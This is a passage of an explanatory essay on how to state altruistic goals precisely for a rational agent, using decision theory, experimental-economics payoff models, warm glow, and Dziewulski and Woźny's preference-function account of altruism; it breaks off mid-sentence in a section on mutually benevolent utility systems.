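# How to define altruistic goals for a rational agent

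## What it means to give a rational agent an altruistic goal

An altruistic goal gives weight to how things go for others, for their own sake. Parents have such goals for their children, and some donors have them for strangers they will never meet. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people act on such goals and why they should. A narrower question is whether anyone can state such a goal precisely enough for an agent to act on it. An agent told only to "make Maria better off" would not know whether to choose a small, certain benefit for her or a gamble on a large one, or whether to give her what she wants or what would be good for her. The tools for making such goals precise come from decision theory (the study of consistent choice), welfare economics (the study of how to rank social outcomes by how well off they leave people) and ethics.

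### Preferences and utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. An agent who prefers one outcome to another ranks it higher. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that preferences in economics are total rankings, meaning that they reflect everything the agent cares about, such as comfort, keeping a promise or a neighbour's health.

Decision theorists call an agent rational when its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. And if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising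 expected utility. This means that one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to gambles. Take an invented agent, Ann, whose neighbour is ill. Ann ranks a full recovery above a partial one and a partial one above none. Suppose she is indifferent between a partial recovery for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of none. Then

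u(partial) = 0.7 × u(full) + 0.3 × u(none).

If u(full) is 1 and u(none) is 0, the partial recovery gets 0.7. If they are 100 and 20 instead, it gets 76. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, because Ann's preferences determine only where the partial recovery lies between the two ends. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because the average of v is a times the average of u, plus b, and the order of the gambles stays the same. Mathematicians call this change of scale a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, since it moves the zero point and changes the size of a degree.

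Other changes of scale do not preserve Ann's preferences between gambles, even when they keep the outcomes in order. Squaring the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0. A coin flip between full recovery and none has an expected utility of 0.5 on either scale. Ann prefers the sure partial recovery (0.7) to the coin flip, but someone with the squared utilities would prefer the coin flip, because the partial recovery has a utility of only 0.49.

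Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, nobody can compare Ann's 0.7 with another person's 0.7, or add the two, without a further judgement about whose gain is larger. This is a problem for any goal with more than one beneficiary.

The example also never mentioned Ann's own welfare. Every outcome concerned her neighbour, and the mathematics still worked. Schmidtz points out in *Reasons for Altruism* that the instrumental view of rationality does not assume people care about welfare, their own or anyone else's. On this view, even Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger can be rational. Consistency alone therefore neither requires altruism nor rules it out.

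### Three senses of altruism, and a book on a bus

Biologists, experimental economists and philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things. In the biological sense, an organism behaves altruistically if it raises another organism's reproductive fitness and lowers its own. Schefczyk and Peacock's *Altruism as a Thick Concept* (2010) distinguishes this from the behavioural sense common in experimental economics, where an action is altruistic if it costs the agent something and benefits someone else. The cost is counted in goods, services or money, and any warm glow the giver may enjoy is left out. It includes opportunity cost, so an act that leaves the agent better off than before is still costly if another available act would have left it better off yet.

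The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines altruistic behaviour in the psychological sense as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is an altruist in the broader senses, but this doesn't imply that she acts for their sake.

Schefczyk and Peacock offer a counterexample to the behavioural definition of altruism. Someone leaves a cherished book on the bus by mistake, and another passenger takes it home and enjoys reading it. The owner has lost something and the passenger has gained something, so under the behavioural definition the owner has acted altruistically. The biological definition has the same problem. If the owner instead forgets a purse of money, and as a result raises one fewer child while the finder raises one more, the owner has acted altruistically under the biological definition.

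Schefczyk and Peacock use the case to show that the definition strains ordinary language. The case matters more for goals, because a goal has to guide a choice before the results are in, and here nothing guided the owner. Turning the behavioural definition into an instruction doesn't help either, because cost is a useful sign of concern for an observer but an odd thing for a concerned agent to want. An agent trying to perform as many costly and beneficial acts as possible would pay to post the book to a reader across the street when it could hand it over for free, because only posting it is costly.

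Under Schefczyk and Peacock's psychological definition, an altruistic agent must aim to benefit another through its own sacrifice, and must reasonably expect to end up worse off overall. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry does not require sacrifice. For example, it describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who calls the box office so that someone else can have it, and treats this as pure altruism. The definition that doesn't require sacrifice is better for writing down a goal.

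Schefczyk and Peacock also require the agent to have good enough reasons to believe the act will help, and this condition is worth keeping. A friend who gives you a lucky mascot before an exam means well, but Schefczyk and Peacock hesitate to call this a serious attempt to raise your mark. The condition suits an agent that maximises expected utility, since such an agent already acts on probabilities. But foreseeing a loss to oneself and a benefit to others is not enough to make an act altruistic. A woman who buys a lottery ticket may know that she will probably lose her money and that the proceeds go to charity, but she buys it to win the prize. If she wanted to help the charity, she could give to it directly.

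### Whose preference it is, and what it is about

One objection is that there can be no rational altruists, because a rational agent maximises its own utility and whoever does that is selfish. Schmid (2009), in *Lending a Hand*, presents a careful version of this objection as a paradox. Behaviour is an action only if it makes sense in terms of the agent's own desires, but it is genuinely altruistic only if it makes sense in terms of the beneficiary's desires and not the altruist's. It seems, then, that no action can be genuinely altruistic.

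The usual answer is that "own" is ambiguous. Schmidtz distinguishes preferences *of* oneself from preferences *regarding* oneself. Every preference an agent acts on is trivially the agent's own, but whether it is selfish depends on its content. When Ann wants her neighbour to recover, she has a preference about someone else. The word "utility" adds nothing to the objection, because it only names the numbers that represent her ranking.

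A version that is harder to refute holds that every desire works like hunger. A giver wants another person's pleasure only for the satisfaction of seeing it, just as a hungry person wants food only for the satisfaction of eating it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry answers with the example of a parent who acts now so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will never see the result, so the satisfaction of seeing it cannot be the parent's goal.

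A parent's utility function can rank two outcomes. In the first, the children prosper, but the parent dies believing they have failed. In the second, the children fail, but the parent dies believing they prosper. A parent who ranks the first higher cannot be seeking a pleasant state of mind, and no condition of rationality forbids that ranking. The egoist's reply that the parent still did what the parent wanted is a tautology if "want" covers whatever moves a person to act.

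Schmid accepts this reply for a wide range of cases but thinks it misses some everyday help. He recalls a story the economist Herbert Gintis told about a passer-by who saw him puzzling over a door, pressed the button that opened it and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks the natural explanation of such quick, unreflective help may be what Gintis was trying to do, rather than an elaborate desire on the passer-by's part to further his interests. That may be right about human psychology, but it poses little problem for defining a goal, because a ranking that puts "he gets in" above "he stays outside" fits the passer-by's choice however little she thought about it.

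### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the assumption that people always pursue their self-interest, and distinguished two ways they depart from it, sympathy and commitment. In his example, if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because your own welfare depends on theirs. If knowing about it leaves you personally no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

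Sen thought that action from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since the sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain. Schmidtz disagrees because, as noted above, he thinks the content of a goal determines whether it is altruistic. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds a middle position in Sen's text, arguing that acting from sympathy need not mean aiming to maximise one's own welfare.

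An invented pill separates the cases. Suppose it costs $1 and removes all distress at the thought of torture, while a rescue costs $100. Someone whose goal is to feel better buys the pill. Someone whose goal is that the torture should stop pays for the rescue, and the relief that follows is a by-product. Both people are sympathetic in Sen's sense, and only one has an altruistic goal. So a definition has to take the other person's good as its object directly, and not by way of the agent's feelings about it. (Other writers use the word differently. Adler, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, means by "sympathy" an attitude of care and concern, which is closer to what the rescuer has.)

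Sen described commitment as counterpreferential choice, or choice against one's own preferences. If he was right, a function that represents a committed person's preferences will get some of that person's choices wrong. In *Rational Fools*, he proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Later, in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he held that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

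An obvious objection to Sen's account of commitment is that nobody can pursue another person's goal without making it their own. The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) includes a defence of Sen which accepts that the objection holds for individual goals but argues that people also have shared goals, which do not reduce to individual ones. Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), suggests a less radical reading, in which a person forms a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another's good first. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, would keep one notion of preference and study the many factors that shape it, including commitment.

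Sen seems plainly right that an agent's utility need not measure its welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that choice may reflect several considerations "of which personal welfare may be just one". That remark is compatible with expected utility maximisation, provided the utility function is not taken to measure welfare.

The other question is whether a single ranking can capture commitment, and the answer depends on how much detail the description of an outcome includes. Suppose Ann can keep a promise or break it. Everyone else ends up with the same money either way, but Ann is $5 poorer if she keeps it. She keeps it. If outcomes list only money, no utility function that rises with Ann's money fits her choice, but one easily fits if outcomes also record whether she kept the promise. With enough detail in the outcomes, however, some utility function will fit almost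 any behaviour, so the claim that committed people maximise utility then carries little information.

Much of what is hard to express as a utility function is not altruism. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* classes returning a borrowed book on time as a moral act, and giving someone a book because they will enjoy it as an altruistic one. Schmidtz draws a similar line between concern, which is caring how life goes for people, and respect, which is accepting limits on what one may do to them, though he counts both as altruism. He imagines Jane, who cares about feeding the poor and has no qualms about taking other people's money to buy the food. An agent with only an altruistic goal may act the same way, because the definition of the goal covers concern and any restraint has to come from something else.

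### Altruism is not impartial benevolence

An agent can care about others without counting everyone equally. An impartially benevolent agent treats its own good as one person's good among all. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry connects this attitude with consequentialism, the view that one should bring about the greatest balance of good over bad. On this view, my good gives me a reason to act because it is somebody's good, and the fact that it is mine adds no weight.

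An altruistic agent can give others more or less weight than impartiality requires. Assume that gains and losses are comparable across people, and suppose an act leaves the agent worse off by 5 and a stranger better off by 3. An agent who cares only about others does it, but an impartial agent refuses because the total falls by 2. If the agent would lose only 2, the impartial agent acts, but an altruist who gives strangers a quarter of the weight it gives itself does not, because it values the stranger's gain at only 0.75. This altruist is far from impartial, even though it has real concern for the stranger.

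Altruists can also favour some people over others. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example, a lifeguard must swim either north to a group that includes a friend or south to a much larger group of strangers. Going north for the friend's sake is altruistic, but a consequentialist will say it is wrong if it does less good overall. A weaker form of impartiality requires only that the same rules apply to everybody, and those rules might permit anyone to save a friend. Thomas Nagel made the stronger claim that it is irrational to give your own good extra weight because it is yours. If he is right, the reason must come from outside the consistency conditions of decision theory, since an egoist can meet those too.

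### What a definition has to supply

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and the instruction "help the Diaz family". Before it can act, someone has to settle six things.

1. The form of dependence, meaning how the family's good enters the agent's preferences. It could be one term in a sum beside the agent's other interests, or it could matter only when those interests leave a tie.
2. The beneficiaries. The parents and their three children presumably count, but perhaps also a grandmother abroad, or a child not yet born.
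3. The welfare measure. The father wants cigarettes and needs a dentist, and the agent must know which of these makes an outcome better for him.
4. The weights. The money could pay for one child's treatment or give each of the five a modest benefit.
5. The treatment of uncertainty. The agent may have to choose between handing over $1,000 and taking an even chance of $2,500 on the family's behalf, and it needs to know whose probabilities and whose attitude to risk to use.
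6. The rule for choice. The agent might look for the best available act or settle for one that is good enough, and if an aunt is also about to send money, the best use of the $1,000 depends on what she does.

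## How another's good can enter an agent's preferences

Economists usually write an altruist's utility as the agent's own payoff plus a term that depends on the other person's payoff. Such formulas are easy to act on when both payoffs are in dollars, but much harder to write when the second term is supposed to be the other person's good. Breitmoser remarks that "concern for the well-being of others" sounds self-explanatory as a definition of altruism until someone tries to turn it into a utility function.

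### Adding the other person's payoff

Most of the payoff formulas come from work on experiments such as the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to pass on to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A dictator who wanted only money would keep everything. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review evidence that many dictators give some away. Gifts cluster at zero and at half the money. In one analysis of over 3,500 dictators who had correctly identified which choice would earn them the most, the average gift was 30.8% of the money.

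In the mid-1990s John Ledyard proposed the simplest formula that allows for such gifts:

u = own payoff + α × (sum of the others' payoffs).

α is how much the agent values a dollar that someone else has. It is zero for an agent who cares only about its own money, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful agent. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) still uses the two-person version because it is easy to work with, and calls α "pure altruism".

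Suppose Ann has $10 to divide with a stranger and her α is 0.3. Keeping everything gives her a utility of 10, an even split gives 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, and giving everything away gives 3, so she keeps the $10. If the experimenter quadruples every gift, each dollar she gives is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her, and she gives away all ten. Because her utility is linear in the amount she gives, Ann gives everything or nothing unless she is exactly indifferent, whereas people in real dictator games often split the money.

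James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) used a curved formula instead:

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is the weight on the dictator's *own* payoff, so a higher a means less concern for the recipient. The number ρ sets the curvature. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, as in Ledyard's model. As ρ falls, the agent cares more about whoever has less, and in the limit only the smaller payoff matters. If each dollar the recipient gets costs the dictator p dollars, the best division satisfies

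own ÷ other = (a × p ÷ (1 − a))^(1/(1 − ρ)).

In their experiment, p ranged from 0.25 to 3. According to Capraro and colleagues, 22.7% of the dictators behaved as if only their own payoff mattered, 14.2% always equalised the payoffs, and 6.2% gave only when a gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost. Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining 57% into three groups and fitted a and ρ to each. The last two columns below show the gifts that the formula above predicts from those fitted values for a dictator with $10.

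| Group | a | ρ | Keeps if $1 given arrives as $1 | Keeps if $1 given arrives as $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | $9.53 | $6.77 |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.654 | −0.350 | $6.16 | $6.97 |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.576 | 0.669 | $7.16 | $1.33 |

The weakly Rawlsian dictator (after John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible) gives up less when gifts quadruple, because a smaller gift already leaves the recipient with about $12. The weakly utilitarian dictator gives up far more, because each dollar given up now brings the recipient four. The Rawlsian looks more altruistic at the ordinary price, and the utilitarian at the low price, so neither a nor ρ alone can measure altruism.

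David Levine (1998) changed Ledyard's formula in another way. In the ultimatum game one player proposes a division of money and the other can refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. If Ledyard's formula is right, the refusals reveal how much spite there is in the population, and proposers facing that much spite should make larger offers than they actually do. Levine therefore let concern depend on the character of the other person. The weight that person i puts on j's payoff becomes

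(αᵢ + λ × αⱼ) ÷ (1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly people respond to each other's altruism. Let Ann's own α be 0.2 and λ be 0.5. Toward a generous person with an α of 0.8, her weight is 0.4. Toward a spiteful person with an α of −0.7, it is −0.1, so she would pay up to ten cents to make that person a dollar poorer. This fits the data from several games quite well. As a goal it is less attractive, since the agent's concern for someone can turn into hostility if that person is nasty enough. (Concern for someone who is concerned about you raises further problems, which a later section takes up.)

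Some experiments also have results that no payoff formula can explain. John List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give the recipients any amount up to $5. About 70% gave something, and $2.50 was a common choice. When he also allowed them to take $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Every earlier division was still possible, so some people must have ranked the same two divisions differently in the two games. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, conclude that people also want to follow their own standards of right and wrong. They propose taking the agent's valuation of its payoff and adding a term for how right the agent thinks an act is.

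This is good evidence against payoff formulas as descriptions of people but weak evidence against them as goals, because an agent can follow Ledyard's formula even if no human does. The extra term doesn't define altruism either, because a person's standards may be about honesty or keeping promises. The problem with payoff formulas as goals is that α is a weight on dollars. With an α of 0.3, Ann values a dollar for a millionaire as much as a dollar for someone who can't pay the rent, and she values a gift to a neighbour just as highly if the neighbour would find it humiliating. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) calls this form of altruism, in which the agent has preferences about another person's outcomes but ignores that person's own preferences, "paternalistic".

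### Warm glow

Economists originally modelled donors to a public good, such as a park or a relief fund, as caring only about what they had left for themselves (x) and the total amount in the fund (G). Suppose a donor gives $50, and the government then taxes her $1 and puts it in the fund. She can restore exactly the x and G she had chosen before by cutting her gift to $49, so she should. Taxes would then crowd out private gifts dollar for dollar, but empirical studies found that they don't.

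In 1990 Andreoni proposed that donors also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow. A donor's utility then depends on private consumption x, the total amount of the public good G, and the donor's own gift g. Simon and colleagues distinguish warm glow from pure altruism and trace the distinction to Kenneth Arrow.

A hypothetical donor shows why the distinction matters for a goal. She has $100, and her utility is x + 0.5G + 1.2g, where x is what she keeps, G is the total a poor family receives, and g is what she gives them. In one outcome, a foundation gives the family $100 and she keeps her money, so her utility is 100 + 50 = 150. In the other, the foundation gives nothing and she gives the family $90, so her utility is 10 + 45 + 108 = 163. She prefers the second outcome, although it leaves the family $10 poorer and her $90 poorer.

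A charity has reason to encourage warm glow in donors because it makes them give, but an agent built to help the family doesn't need it. If its money has other good uses, such an agent should cut its gift when someone else pays, exactly as the original model predicted. That prediction fails for human donors, but this is no reason to put the g term into the definition.

### Altruism as a change in preferences

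In *Varieties of Altruism*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2010) defines altruism by comparing what a person wants in two situations. A woman alone with an orange wants to eat all of it. When a hungry friend walks in, she wants to give him half. On Kitcher's account, her desire is altruistic if it has moved toward what she thinks her friend wants, if it moved because she thinks he wants it, and if she doesn't expect the change to serve the desires she had when alone.

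Kitcher treats altruism as having five dimensions: intensity (how far the agent's desires move), range (for which people), scope (in which situations), discernment (how well the agent sees what its acts will do to others) and empathetic skill (how accurately it reads what they want). Somebody can be intensely altruistic toward two children and indifferent to everyone else. The last two dimensions are abilities and not part of the goal, so an agent that misreads everyone can have a thoroughly altruistic goal and serve it badly.

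Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, also start from how preferences change, and they define the change mathematically. They describe a parent who chooses for herself and a descendant, but the same mathematics fits any agent and beneficiary. Suppose Omar is choosing a holiday for himself and Lena, and the options are the sea, the mountains and the city. In the model, Omar has a *preference function*, A, which takes Lena's ranking of the options and returns the ranking Omar acts on, so his ranking can change with hers. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so A is a table with 13 rows, each giving Omar's ranking for one ranking that Lena might have.

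Some rows show what Omar wants apart from Lena. Dziewulski and Woźny call A *anchored* if there is a ranking D such that, whenever Lena is indifferent between two options, Omar orders those two as D does. They call D his core preferences, and interpret it as what he would want in isolation. If Lena doesn't care where they go, Omar simply follows D. (D is unique as long as the set of possible beneficiaries is varied enough. Roughly, for any two options that people could disagree about, there must be someone who is indifferent between them.)

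Let Omar's core preferences be sea first, then mountains, then city. Here are some of the people he could be:

- A conformist always adopts Lena's ranking, A(≽) = ≽, where ≽ stands for her preferences. His core ranking is complete indifference, so this Omar would have no holiday wishes of his own.
- An egocentric agent ignores her ranking, A(≽) = D, and always goes to the sea if he can.
- A contrarian reverses her ranking.
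- An agent who follows the Borda rule, a voting method, gives each option points for its place in both rankings and adds them up.

Suppose Lena ranks the mountains first, the city second and the sea last. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Adding the agent's points to Lena's gives the sea 3 + 1 = 4 points, the mountains 2 + 3 = 5 and the city 1 + 2 = 3, so the Borda agent goes to the mountains.

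### Why "the other's utility" needs a scale

Dziewulski and Woźny show with a small example that defining Omar's utility as his own value for an option plus Lena's utility is incomplete, although using her utility may seem more natural than using the points.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, 0 and 1, and the beneficiary prefers 0. The agent's own value for each option is the option's number, so by that value alone it would prefer 1. The agent ranks the options by adding the beneficiary's utility to its own value. The utility functions U(x) = −x/2 and U′(x) = −2x both correctly represent the beneficiary's preference, because each gives option 0 a utility of zero and option 1 a negative utility.

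| | Option 0 | Option 1 | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value + U | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 |
| Own value + U′ | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The beneficiary's preferences and the agent's rule are the same in both rows, but the agent's choice reverses. "Add the other's utility" therefore doesn't define a goal until someone picks one of the many utility functions that represent the beneficiary's preferences.

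Using gambles to measure utility doesn't solve the problem, because U′ is four times U, and changing the unit leaves preferences between gambles the same, as it did for Ann and her neighbour. Ledyard's formula avoids the problem because dollars already have a unit, but it then counts dollars rather than how much the person wants them.

This would matter little if the agent only ever had one beneficiary. Adding U′ with a weight of 1 is the same as adding U with a weight of 4, so one could pick either function and adjust the weight until the choices looked right. But a general goal has to work for any beneficiary, so it needs a rule that picks one utility function for each set of preferences a person might have, and different rules give different goals.

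One such rule is to count places in a ranking, as the Borda agent does. This makes Omar's choice definite, but the choice now depends on which holidays are on the list. Suppose a lake and a desert are added, so that Omar ranks the five options sea, lake, desert, mountains, city, and Lena ranks them mountains, city, sea, lake, desert. With five points for first place and one for last, the sea gets 5 + 3 = 8 and the mountains get 2 + 5 = 7. Omar now prefers the sea, although neither his own ranking of the sea against the mountains nor Lena's has changed. Whether any other scale is better justified is a question about how to compare people, which comes up again when an agent has to weigh several beneficiaries against each other.

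### When one agent is more altruistic than another

Dziewulski and Woźny's definition of "more altruistic" needs no scale at all. One agent is more altruistic than another if the beneficiary always likes the first agent's choices at least as much as the second's. "Always" covers every ranking the beneficiary might have and every menu of options. (If an agent has several equally good choices, the definition compares the whole sets.)

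Their Theorem 1 shows that it is enough to check pairs of options, since checking every menu would be impractical. If the two agents are called Less and More, then More is more altruistic than Less exactly when two conditions hold for every pair in which the beneficiary strictly prefers one option. If Less ranks the beneficiary's favourite at least as high as the other option, so does More, and if Less ranks it strictly higher, so does More. Economists call this a single-crossing condition.

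To prove this, first suppose the condition fails for some pair of options. From a menu of just those two, either Less is willing to choose the beneficiary's favourite and More is not, or Less insists on it while More would accept the other. Either way, More isn't more altruistic. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, but from some larger menu Less picks an option x that the beneficiary strictly prefers to More's pick, y. Less ranks x at least as high as y, so More does too, and x must also be among More's best options. Similarly, y must be among Less's best options, because if Less ranked x strictly above y, More would too and wouldn't have picked y. Both agents are therefore indifferent between x and y, so their different picks are not a counterexample.

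The holiday example illustrates the condition. If we multiply Lena's points by a weight w before adding them to Omar's, the sea gets 3 + w, the mountains 2 + 3w and the city 1 + 2w in the original three-option case.

| Weight on Lena's points | Omar's ranking |
|---|---|
| w = 0 | sea, mountains, city |
| w = 1 | mountains, sea, city |
| w = 3 | mountains, city, sea |

The mountains overtake the sea when w passes 0.5, and the city overtakes the sea when w passes 2. Both changes bring the agent's ranking closer to Lena's, and neither reverses at a higher weight. Dziewulski and Woźny show that a higher weight always makes a Borda agent more altruistic in their sense.

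The conformist is at least as altruistic as any other agent, since the beneficiary could not choose better for herself. If every ranking is possible, every agent is at least as altruistic as the contrarian. But many agents are not comparable. If one egocentric agent always goes to the sea and another always goes to the mountains, people who love the sea are better off with the first and people who love the mountains are better off with the second, so neither agent is more altruistic.

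The definition also separates altruism from gift size. In *Revealed Altruism*, Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008) had already defined a "more altruistic than" ordering for preferences over money payoffs. Dziewulski and Woźny argue that this approach in effect equates altruism with larger gifts, and that a larger gift can be a misleading sign of altruism when the recipient cares about more than the amount received.

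Suppose a recipient feels some resentment at having less than the giver and a lot of guilt at having more. Her utility is the amount she receives, minus half of any amount by which the giver has more than she does, minus twice any amount by which she has more than the giver. If someone divides $10 with her, her utility is −5 if she gets nothing, 5 if she gets half and 10 − 20 = −10 if she gets all of it. A giver who cares about her might therefore hand over $5, while a sufficiently spiteful one hands over all $10 because that leaves her worst off. Dziewulski and Woźny think guilt this strong is unlikely in practice, given existing estimates of people's preferences. For most recipients, a larger gift can still be read as a sign of greater altruism, and they prove that among altruists who want to keep money for themselves, the more altruistic one gives at least as much.

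In their other application, pocket money, a more altruistic parent gives more, provided that parent and child agree about the goods they share. If they disagree, a more altruistic parent might cut the pocket money and spend the savings on a family car that the child likes much better.

### When an agent is altruistic at all

Dziewulski and Woźny define "altruistic" in terms of "more altruistic" by comparing an agent with an egocentric version of itself, which has the same core preferences and always follows them. Omar is altruistic if he is more altruistic than his egocentric version, and antagonistic if he is less altruistic.

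Their Theorem 2 turns this into a condition on Omar's own choices. He is altruistic exactly when, for any two options, these two things hold:

1. If Lena and his core preferences both rank one option at least as high as the other, so does he.
2. If his core preferences rank that option strictly higher, so does he.

This is a form of the Pareto principle, under which one option should rank above another if everyone concerned prefers it. The two parties here are Lena and Omar as he would be if he were choosing only for himself. Both prefer the mountains to the city, so an altruistic Omar must too. They disagree about whether the sea is better than the mountains, so he may rank those two in either order.

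An observer could test one consequence of the theorem without knowing Omar's core preferences. Suppose Omar takes Lena to the sea although she prefers the mountains. If he is altruistic, his core preferences must favour the sea. He would then have to choose the sea again with a companion who also wants the sea, because their preferences would not conflict. If he takes that companion to the mountains instead, he is not altruistic toward both.

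Theorem 3 shows that, among altruists with the same core preferences, being more altruistic is the same as moving further from those preferences. In the table above, Omar departs from his core ranking on one pair of options when w is 1 and on two when w is 3. Dziewulski and Woźny interpret this to mean that more altruistic people find it easier to give up what they would have wanted alone.

The framework also covers warm glow. The donor with utility x + 0.5G + 1.2g prefers to be the one who gives even when the family gets the same amount either way. By definition, what she prefers when the family is indifferent belongs to her core preferences, so these include both the warm glow and her wish to keep her money. Only the 0.5G term represents concern for the family, and without it she would be egocentric however much she gave.

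### How much the definition rules out

The egocentric agent passes the test in Theorem 2 because he always follows his core preferences, including when Lena agrees. Dziewulski and Woźny acknowledge this, and note that egocentric agents count as both altruistic and antagonistic. An engineer who gave an agent the goal "satisfy Theorem 2" could therefore get one that always ignores the beneficiary.

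A stricter condition excludes some of these agents. Simon and colleagues adopt a definition from Simon's earlier work, which requires an altruist to prefer any change that improves the other person's outcome, by that person's own judgment, and leaves the altruist's own outcome the same. An agent that cares only about its own money fails this condition because it is indifferent to a gift to somebody else that costs it nothing. The condition works because each outcome has a separate part for each person, but outcomes in the holiday example aren't divided this way. Omar's core preferences rank the three options without ties, so he is never indifferent where Lena has a preference, and he never violates the stricter condition even if he always picks the sea.

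Even where the stricter condition works, it requires very little. In Ledyard's formula, an α of 0.000001 satisfies it. Such an agent would help if it lost nothing by doing so, but wouldn't give up a cent to save a stranger from losing $1,000. Both definitions set a minimum, and neither specifies how much concern is enough, because they leave open what happens when the agent's wishes conflict with the beneficiary's. Leaving this open also lets Dziewulski and Woźny do without a scale. Simon and colleagues hold that every model of altruistic preferences relies on some comparison between people, at least implicitly, and *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about people who knowingly help others at their own expense. Theorem 2 needs no comparison because it only covers cases without a conflict. When Omar gives up the sea for Lena's sake, he treats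 her gain as worth more than his loss, and any complete goal has to contain a rule for weighing the two.

Another limit of Dziewulski and Woźny's framework is that it cannot distinguish a selfish agent from a devoted father who makes his son practise the piano every day, whatever the boy wants, because he is convinced it will enrich the boy's life. Neither agent's ranking responds to the beneficiary's preferences, so both have a constant preference function, which Dziewulski and Woźny call both "egocentric" and "paternalistic". Whether the father's devotion is altruism depends on what counts as benefiting someone, and their definition assumes that the beneficiary's preferences decide this.

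It also matters which of those preferences the agent uses, because Lena's ranking might already include a wish that Omar enjoy himself. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* uses only the self-regarding part, so each person's concern for another follows what the other wants for herself, including her attitude to risk. Dziewulski and Woźny do not restrict the ranking that goes into A in this way.

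Finally, the model has only one beneficiary, whose preferences the agent knows exactly. If Lena's brother joins the trip and wants the city, Omar needs a function that takes both siblings' preferences and has some way of settling disagreements between them. And if Omar is only 60% sure that Lena prefers the mountains, his table gives his preferences for the case where she does and the case where she doesn't, but not for when he is unsure.

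## When the beneficiaries are altruists too

If Lena and Omar care equally about each other's holidays, what he wants depends on what she wants, which depends on what he wants. The same circularity appears in formulas that add the other person's utility to the agent's own payoff, though those formulas often have a solution.

### Solving the circle

Let u₁ be Ann's payoff and u₂ Carl's, and suppose that each of them adds a multiple of the other's utility:

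U₁ = u₁ + a × U₂

U₂ = u₂ + b × U₁

(Assume that someone has already fixed the units.) Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + a × u₂ + ab × U₁. Unless ab is exactly 1, it follows that

U₁ = (u₁ + a × u₂) ÷ (1 − ab)

U₂ = (u₂ + b × u₁) ÷ (1 − ab).

Suppose Ann's payoff is 10 and Carl's is 4. If a and b are both 0.5, Ann's utility is 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 and Carl's is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12. Repeated rounds of response lead to the same utilities. If each first responds only to the other's payoff, their utilities are 12 and 9. If each then responds to the other's new utility, they become 14.5 and 10, then 15 and 11.25. They converge to 16 and 12 because each person's utility changes by only half as much as the other's did in the previous round.

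If a and b are both 2, the same formulas give Ann a utility of −6 and Carl a utility of −8, although both payoffs are positive and the two are devoted to each other. Raising Ann's payoff from 10 to 13 lowers her utility to −7 and Carl's to −10, so an agent that maximised either utility would try to reduce both payoffs. The negative utilities solve the equations, but the rounds never approach them. Instead, the utilities rise to 18 and 24, then 58 and 40, then 90 and 120, and keep growing.

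If a and b are both 1, Ann's utility has to equal itself plus 14, which is impossible. If both payoffs are instead zero, because Ann and Carl care only about each other, any utility works as long as they both have the same one.

When ab is less than 1, the divisor 1 − ab is a positive constant, so Ann ranks outcomes by u₁ + a × u₂. This is Ledyard's formula with α equal to a, and it includes Carl's payoff but not his utility. Between two people, then, mutual concern scales up the utilities without changing any choice. With three people, it can change choices. Suppose a grandmother gives her daughter's utility a weight of 0.5, and the daughter does the same for her own son. The grandmother then gives the boy's payoff a weight of 0.25, although he doesn't appear in her formula.

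### How much concern a group can hold

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when a system like this gives each person a unique utility function over allocations of goods. He showed that the well-behaved systems are those that fit the theory of "dominant-diagonal" matrices. Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that person i puts on person j's utility, and assume that no weight is negative. The condition is that there are positive numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, one per person, such that for every person i

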